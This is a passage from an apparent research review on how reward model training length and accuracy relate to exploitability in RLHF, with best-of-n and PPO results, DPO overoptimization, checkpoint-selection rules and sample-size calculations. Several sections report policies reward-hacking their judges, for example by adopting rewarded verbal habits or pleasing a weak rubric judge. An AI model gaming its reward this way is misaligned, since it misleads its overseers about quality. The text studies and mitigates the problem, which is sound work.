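The PPO results hardly depended on reward model accuracy. The starting policy scored 54.1, and PPO raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7 with each of nine reward models, whose benchmark accuracies ranged from about 50 to 69. The correlation between accuracy and PPO result was about −0.25. More epochs went with a slightly lower PPO result in all four pairs, but three of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs with identical settings.

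Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each policy, chosen across several PPO settings. A policy that improved and then collapsed would therefore look as good as one that stayed stable. Longer reward model training could make late overoptimization much worse without affecting these numbers.

The language model that the reward model was built from mattered more. One reward model built from a different language model than the policy had a benchmark accuracy of 72.9 and the highest best-of-16 score, 56.4. With PPO, it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. A developer who chose a checkpoint by best-of-n results could therefore pick one that works poorly for reinforcement learning.

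### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning depends on the size of score gaps as well as their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyzed this through reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the policy's own responses to one prompt. If the policy's likely responses all score about the same, it has little to learn from. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

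(reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. A policy can improve very slowly even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some from an existing dataset and others from the policy itself. A larger reward model provided the true reward. They put all the scores on a common scale, so differences in scale don't explain the results.

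| Share of pairs from the policy | Accuracy on dataset pairs | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.63 |

The experiment also included a sixth reward model, a version of the true reward with the same ranking but a variance of only 0.11. After one epoch of policy training, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on dataset pairs. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, which included a reward model built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. The table is more informative because it shows that the reward model that ranked the policy's own responses worst had the highest accuracy on dataset pairs, the usual kind of held-out accuracy.

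The reward model's accuracy mattered more with longer policy training. When policies were trained against learned reward models, their true reward leveled off sooner than when they were trained against the true reward, and it sometimes fell. Policies trained against more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a smaller KL distance. A reward model can therefore look better after a fixed number of policy updates just because it moves the policy faster.

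Reward variance may explain part of the accuracy paradox. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the smallest policy, the best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones, but the best reward model for factuality gave less variable rewards. Variation over a training run also differs from variation across responses to one prompt, so the explanation remains tentative.

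### When the policy is its own reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), have no separate reward model, but the policy's own probabilities imply a reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Each update therefore changes the reward model and the policy together, so the two clocks described at the start can't be told apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* covers three such methods, with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries from the dataset.

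With small values of β, which constrain the policy loosely, most of the largest policies performed best after a quarter of the first epoch, then got worse as their KL distance grew. Among policies of the same size, neither the accuracy of the implied reward nor the loss was clearly related to the quality of the summaries.

One reason is that the comparisons don't determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside them. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains two comparisons of the first and second, with opposite labels. The DPO loss is lowest whenever these two responses have equal implied rewards. A policy can achieve this by splitting its probability evenly between them, or by putting nearly all of it on the third response, which no one has judged.

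The early decline happened before any comparison was repeated, so it isn't the first rise of an epoch-wise double descent. It also doesn't show that the implied reward became easier to exploit, because the policy may have moved too far. A researcher could test this by freezing the implied reward at several checkpoints and using each one to rank the same responses from the starting policy.

### What each comparison leaves uncontrolled

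| Study | What differs between reward models | Reward model training | What remains uncontrolled or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Random seed | 5 epochs | Training time never varies |
| Wolf and colleagues | Comparisons from successive policies | 5 epochs per round | Source and amount of data change together |
| Chen and colleagues | Training steps | Up to 5,730 steps | Accuracy and KL distance also change |
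| Raychev and colleagues, seven checkpoints | Training steps | About a ninth of an epoch | Variation between single runs, and KL distance |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | Epochs, in four pairs | 1 to 3 epochs | Variation between seeds, and larger n |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | Epochs, in four pairs | 1 to 3 epochs | KL distance, and decline after the best checkpoint |
| Razin and colleagues | Source of comparisons | Not varied | Accuracy and reward variance change together |
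| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Training steps and β | Up to 1 epoch | Reward model and policy change together |

Only the best-of-16 pairs measure how exploitability changes with the number of epochs at a fixed amount of optimization. They suggest that exploitability at small n roughly follows accuracy over the first three epochs. For stronger optimization, the seeds of Coste and colleagues and the late checkpoints of Raychev and colleagues suggest that small differences in loss or accuracy don't reliably predict exploitability. None of these experiments includes a reward model whose accuracy fell and then recovered, so they can't show whether exploitability would recover too.

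A researcher could extend the best-of-n design to many checkpoints without repeating most of the computation. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours to generate 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with both the small and the gold reward models. The responses and their gold scores don't depend on the checkpoint, so they could be reused. Each additional checkpoint would require only new scores from a 44-million-parameter model.

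## Choosing a reward model checkpoint before policy optimization

A developer choosing among saved reward model checkpoints can reasonably rely on held-out accuracy if the policy optimization will be best-of-n sampling with a small n. For stronger optimization, it is safer to use each checkpoint to select responses at the planned strength and have an independent judge score them. Neither method can find a second descent unless training ran long enough for one to occur.

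### Four selection rules

The simplest rule is to train for one epoch and keep that checkpoint. This requires no validation data, but it is only a convention and can be wrong for a given dataset. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on 18 combinations of starting model and data, and in eight of them the best model had trained for two epochs.

Validation loss depends on the reward model's confidence as well as how it orders responses, so growing scores can make a good late checkpoint look bad. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy avoids that problem, but counts an error on two poor responses as heavily as an error on two good ones. A best-of-n test directly measures what the developer cares about, but requires generating and judging many responses.

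The table applies these rules to the possible combinations of accuracy and exploitability curves. Its entries hold when validation loss is lowest near the first accuracy peak, as it was in most of the reward model runs described earlier.

| Held-out accuracy | Exploitability | What works | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, falls, rises | Falls, rises, falls at the same epochs | Highest accuracy over the whole run | One epoch or lowest loss, if the second peak is higher |
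| Rises, falls, rises | Falls throughout | Highest accuracy, if the second peak is higher | One epoch or lowest loss |
| Rises, falls, rises | Falls, then rises for good | Often one epoch or lowest loss | Highest accuracy, if the second peak is higher |
| Rises, then levels off | Falls, then rises for good | Earliest checkpoint close to the highest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
| Rises, then levels off | Falls, rises, falls | Direct test only | Everything else, except by luck |
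| Rises, then falls for good | Falls, then levels off | Usually highest accuracy or lowest loss | Stopping while exploitability is still falling |

A direct test works in every row, but only for the values of n the developer tries and only if the judge measures true reward.

The invented three-group example from the theory section shows how much the selection rule can matter when accuracy levels off. Accuracy is highest at about t = 450, where the policy loses 27% of the possible gain. Squared test error is lowest at about t = 210, where the policy loses 20%. The earliest checkpoint within one percentage point of the highest accuracy comes at about t = 133, where the policy loses 19%, almost the best possible result. It comes this close partly by luck, but preferring the earlier of two checkpoints with similar accuracy is sensible whenever errors might be growing on responses outside the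 test set.

### Studies of checkpoint selection

Most published comparisons of selection rules concern policies, not reward models. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared checkpoints from 75 training runs of language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.76 points less accurate on test questions than the last checkpoint.

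In 60 of these runs, they also chose checkpoints by the accuracy of generated answers to about 300 validation questions. This beat choosing by validation loss by 0.71 points, but it beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, give or take about a third of a point. Twelve new runs on commonsense questions gave a similar result, even with 1,024 validation questions, so a rule that does much better than validation loss may still not be worth the effort.

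Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, trained 30-billion-parameter agents for four epochs. Validation loss was lowest around step 600 of 1,396 and then rose. For one of the three models they followed, step 600 was also the best checkpoint, and accuracy fell by 4.9 points by the end. The other two were best at the last step, but they beat step 600 by only 0.4 and 0.7 points on about 1,100 questions, which is too little to show that validation loss was a poor way to choose a checkpoint. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also selected checkpoints on the same benchmarks they reported.

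*Paritok-4B* (2026), which trains a model to shorten the context given to coding agents, ignored loss and compared the last five checkpoints on 100 held-out examples. The checkpoints were within three points of one another on the main accuracy measure. Step 2,200 was slightly better than the others, but the paper released step 2,000 because only that checkpoint passed all four of its tests on real workloads.

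*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a policy checkpoint by its recent training rewards on the questions where the model was least certain. The paper reports a consistent advantage, but results varied widely across its three seeds. On one competition test, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% at the checkpoint chosen by this rule, 47.5% at the final checkpoint and 52.5% at the one chosen by validation reward, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points for the validation-reward score. A similar rule could backfire for reward models, because the pairs that are hardest for a reward model to rank may also have the noisiest labels.

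These results don't carry over directly to reward models. A policy's validation loss measures how probable it makes the reference answers, while its usefulness depends on the answers it writes itself. A reward model's loss and accuracy are both measured on the same preference pairs. The more important mismatch for a reward model is between those pairs and the responses that policy optimization selects.

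In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) ranked their reward models by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, then used them for best-of-n sampling with n up to 1,000. In one setting, the second most accurate reward model selected better summaries than the most accurate one. The models came from different training runs, so this isn't evidence about training time, but it is another reason not to choose a checkpoint because of a small lead in accuracy.

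### Choosing an independent judge

A judge that shares the reward model's errors will approve of responses that exploit them. *PragReST* (2026) describes a careful procedure for choosing among policy checkpoints, which tests all of them on exactly the same held-out questions. But the selection score is the training reward itself, so the procedure can detect memorized questions but not a policy that has learned to please the judge. (The final results do come from separate benchmarks.)

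In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading a training judge's score can be. They trained policies against a language model that checked responses against a list of criteria, then scored the same responses with a panel of three stronger models from different developers. When the training judge was weak, its score rose until or nearly until the end of training, while the panel's score peaked midway. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

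Even the panel missed some problems. Strong judges preferred the trained policy when they used the list of criteria, but without the list they preferred the original model, partly because the trained policy's responses were less accurate and less concise. A test of reward model checkpoints should therefore use a judge that differs from the reward model in both training and instructions. In an experiment with a gold reward model, the gold model is the judge.

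### Measuring both curves in one run

The basic design is the gold reward model experiment with a much longer training run. A researcher could have a gold model label 10,000 comparisons, flip a quarter of the training labels in one condition and none in another, and train a small reward model on each set. The test labels should stay clean, since flipping them would make any double descent look smaller.

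Changes in early training happen within a fraction of an epoch, while a second descent may take hundreds of epochs, so checkpoints should be spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. If each checkpoint comes 1.33 times as late as the one before, 33 checkpoints cover training from a tenth of an epoch to 1,000 epochs.

The run has to continue well past the point where the model fits its training labels, including the flipped ones. Overall training accuracy is a poor guide to when that happens. In *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), a reward model's training accuracy rose quickly while its test accuracy leveled off at 56%, but the training curve can't show how many wrong labels the model had fitted. Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of their training labels and tracked the correct and flipped labels separately. After 10,000 steps, individual reward models reproduced about 90% of the correct labels but slightly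 less than half of the flipped ones, so they had probably not reached the point where a peak in error would be most likely.

No standard exists for how long the remaining training should last. A reasonable minimum would be 100 times the number of epochs it takes for overfitting to begin, since the ratio was about 70 in the seven-layer image network of Kubo and colleagues. The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up, or the researcher should at least report the full schedule.

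Best-of-n tests at several values of n can share one pool of responses. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) used 16 proofs, graded by human experts, for each of 29 problems and drew random subsets to estimate the result for each n from 1 to 16. It also plotted the highest expert score in each subset as a ceiling. The gap between that ceiling and a selector's curve is the selector's exploitability.

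For a model that gives each response a score, random subsets aren't necessary. Suppose the pool holds N responses to a prompt, and let G_i be the gold score of the response that the reward model ranks i-th from the bottom. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the average gold score of best-of-n is

Σ G_i · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed over i from n to N

The fraction is the probability that response i is the highest-ranked of n responses drawn from the pool without replacement. With four responses and n = 2, the probabilities from bottom to top are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Ranking the responses by gold score instead gives the highest value any reward model could reach under the same formula. The pool should be several times larger than the largest n, because when n equals the pool size N, there is only one possible subset.

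Values of n such as 4, 16, 256 and 4,096 would cover both light and heavy optimization. Scoring the pool used by Coste and colleagues (12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts) with 33 checkpoints from each of five seeds would require about two billion reward model scores. A researcher could avoid most of this scoring by testing every checkpoint on 1,000 responses per prompt and using the full pool only for a few epochs chosen in advance.

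Before any reinforcement learning, the researcher should divide each checkpoint's scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of responses. Shifting the scores to an average of zero, as Quan did, isn't enough. The researcher should still compare policies at equal KL distance, and could limit the comparison to the checkpoints at the first accuracy peak, the lowest point after it, the second peak and the end of training.

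### How many test pairs and seeds

If a reward model orders a share p of N independent test pairs correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point with 2,000 pairs and 0.5 points with 8,400. Halving it takes about four times as many pairs. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured 70% on 2,000 pairs is compatible with a true accuracy from 68% to 72%.

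If two checkpoints are tested on separate sets of 2,000 pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points. Testing both on the same pairs is much more precise, because pairs that both checkpoints order correctly, or both order wrongly, cancel out. The standard error is then √(d/N), as given earlier, where d is the share of pairs the checkpoints order differently and N is the number of pairs. With 2,000 pairs, it is 0.9 points if d is 15%, and 0.5 points for neighboring checkpoints that disagree on only 5% of pairs.

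A true difference of two standard errors would still go undetected about half the time. To detect a true difference of δ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 7.85 · d/δ² pairs. The table uses d = 15%.

| True difference | Pairs needed, clean labels | Pairs needed, 25% of test labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,300 | 5,200 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 11,800 |
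| 1 point | 11,800 | 47,100 |

These figures assume independent pairs. If several pairs share a prompt or a response, the set contains less information than the same number of independent pairs would, and the researcher should estimate the error by resampling whole prompts.

The highest score among many checkpoints tends to overstate that checkpoint's accuracy. Suppose 33 checkpoints are equally accurate, any two disagree on 15% of pairs, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. On 2,000 pairs, the highest score will be about 1.3 percentage points above the average by chance. Neighboring checkpoints in a real run make similar errors, so the effect should be smaller, but it could still be mistaken for a modest second peak.

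Chang and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their test questions in half. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other. A researcher looking for a second descent should likewise choose the peak and trough epochs on one set of pairs and measure the difference on another.

When policy checkpoints are too close to separate, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) shortlists those whose average reward is statistically close to the best, then narrows the list using a reward adjusted for response length. It reports results on separate data. For reward models, one could shortlist checkpoints by held-out accuracy and make the final choice with a best-of-n test.

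More test pairs can't replace more training seeds. The researcher should calculate the change between two epochs within each run, then measure how much that change varies across runs. Five seeds would be a reasonable start, but they wouldn't be enough to detect a small effect if the runs vary a lot.

### Averaging weights instead of choosing one checkpoint

Weight averaging makes the choice of a single run matter less. Ramé and colleagues trained several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different data orders and slightly different settings, and averaged their weights. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, unlike an ensemble that combines scores. The method relies on shared pretraining, which keeps the weights compatible enough to average.

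With a quarter of the training labels flipped, the averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble of the same models, and it was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the runs' scores makes the feature's influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights in a two-layer network makes it proportional to p². A feature learned in 90% of runs then has about 20 times the influence of one learned in 20% of runs under weight averaging, compared with 4.5 times under score averaging. Weight averaging therefore suppresses features that only some runs use to fit wrong labels, but not a bias that every run learns.

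In reinforcement learning, the policy trained against the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against a single reward model. The language model that had labeled the training comparisons also judged the policies, so this shows less exploitation as measured by that model's preferences, but not necessarily by people's. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the decline in quality but didn't raise the peak.

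Averaging checkpoints from one run takes less compute than averaging separate runs, but Ramé and colleagues found that it helped less when they combined checkpoints from steps 8,000 and 10,000. They attribute this to early checkpoints being less accurate and late ones being too similar to each other. They didn't test checkpoints hundreds of epochs apart, so it is unknown whether averaging would help after a second descent. Averaging separate runs still requires deciding how long to train each one.

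### Long training or new comparisons

The 70-epoch run estimated earlier for an 8-billion-parameter reward model would take about 4,500 GPU-hours, or $9,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. At an assumed $1 per human comparison, the same money would buy 9,000 new comparisons, which would nearly double a dataset of 10,000 but add only about 3% to one of 270,000. Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gold score grows very slowly with the number of ordinary comparisons, so adding 3% more of the same kind would probably make little difference.

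Comparisons of the current policy's responses are probably more valuable, as Wolf and colleagues' retraining experiments suggest. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues had less success in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). They trained a clinical counseling policy against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, while using another language model to look for habits the reward model seemed to reward, such as starting replies with "Okay". They then added about 15,000 pairs aimed at these habits to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model.

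The new reward model's test accuracy barely changed, rising from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy trained against it still improved and then got worse on an outside benchmark, mostly through different habits than before. Held-out accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to exploits, and removing known exploits can leave others. But no psychologist judged the new pairs. The researchers chose the preferred responses partly because the old reward model scored them highly, so the new data may have repeated some of that model's errors. Fresh human judgments might have worked better.

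Penalizing such habits during policy training helped more. On the counseling benchmark, which uses a five-axis rating, the average score late in training was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. A developer who can monitor the policy this way has less to gain from finding the best reward model checkpoint.

For most developers, new comparisons or closer monitoring are a better use of money than training longer in search of a second descent. They address errors on the responses the policy actually produces, whereas longer training can only reuse the old comparisons. The search makes more sense when new labels are unavailable or very expensive, the dataset is small enough that hundreds of epochs take little compute, and many policies will use the resulting reward model. Even then, a pilot with a small reward model should come first. If its clean test accuracy doesn't recover after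 it has fitted the training labels, or recovers without any improvement in best-of-n results, there is little reason to do the full-size run.
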